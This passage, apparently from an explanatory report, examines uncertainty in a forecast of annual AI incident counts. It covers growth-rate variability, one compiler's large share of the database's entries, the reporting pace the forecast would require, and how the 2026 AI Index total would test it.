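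The second condition matters more. Even if the current growth rate were known exactly and incidents had no random scatter, the annual rate could still change. If it typically moved up or down by 0.1 each year, a mild change from 55% growth to 41% or 72%, the 90% range after five years would run from 2.7 to 31 times the 2025 level. The Observatory's count changed direction within months, although a broad annual database should be less volatile than a search for one type of incident on one platform. The forecasters note that growth would probably level off once AI use is widespread, and that their model does not include this.

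They also point out that a single person compiled half of the reports in the database, so the forecast is partly a prediction about one person's work. If the same share applies to incidents and this person's output stays constant, everyone else would have to contribute 11 times as much as before for the total to rise sixfold, and 21 times as much for it to rise elevenfold. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the database added 466 entries, including both old and new events. Recording 2,200 to 4,000 incidents a year would require about five to nine times that pace. More editors or better software could achieve this, but then part of the growth could come from a higher reporting rate.

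The AI Index's total for 2026 will be a first check on the forecast, which implies between about 520 and 585 incidents if growth is constant. If the dispersion ratio is 4, a total below about 430 or above about 680 would count against the forecast. A total between those limits would fit it, but would fit many of the wider ranges just as well and would not show whether 6 or 11 is the better multiple.
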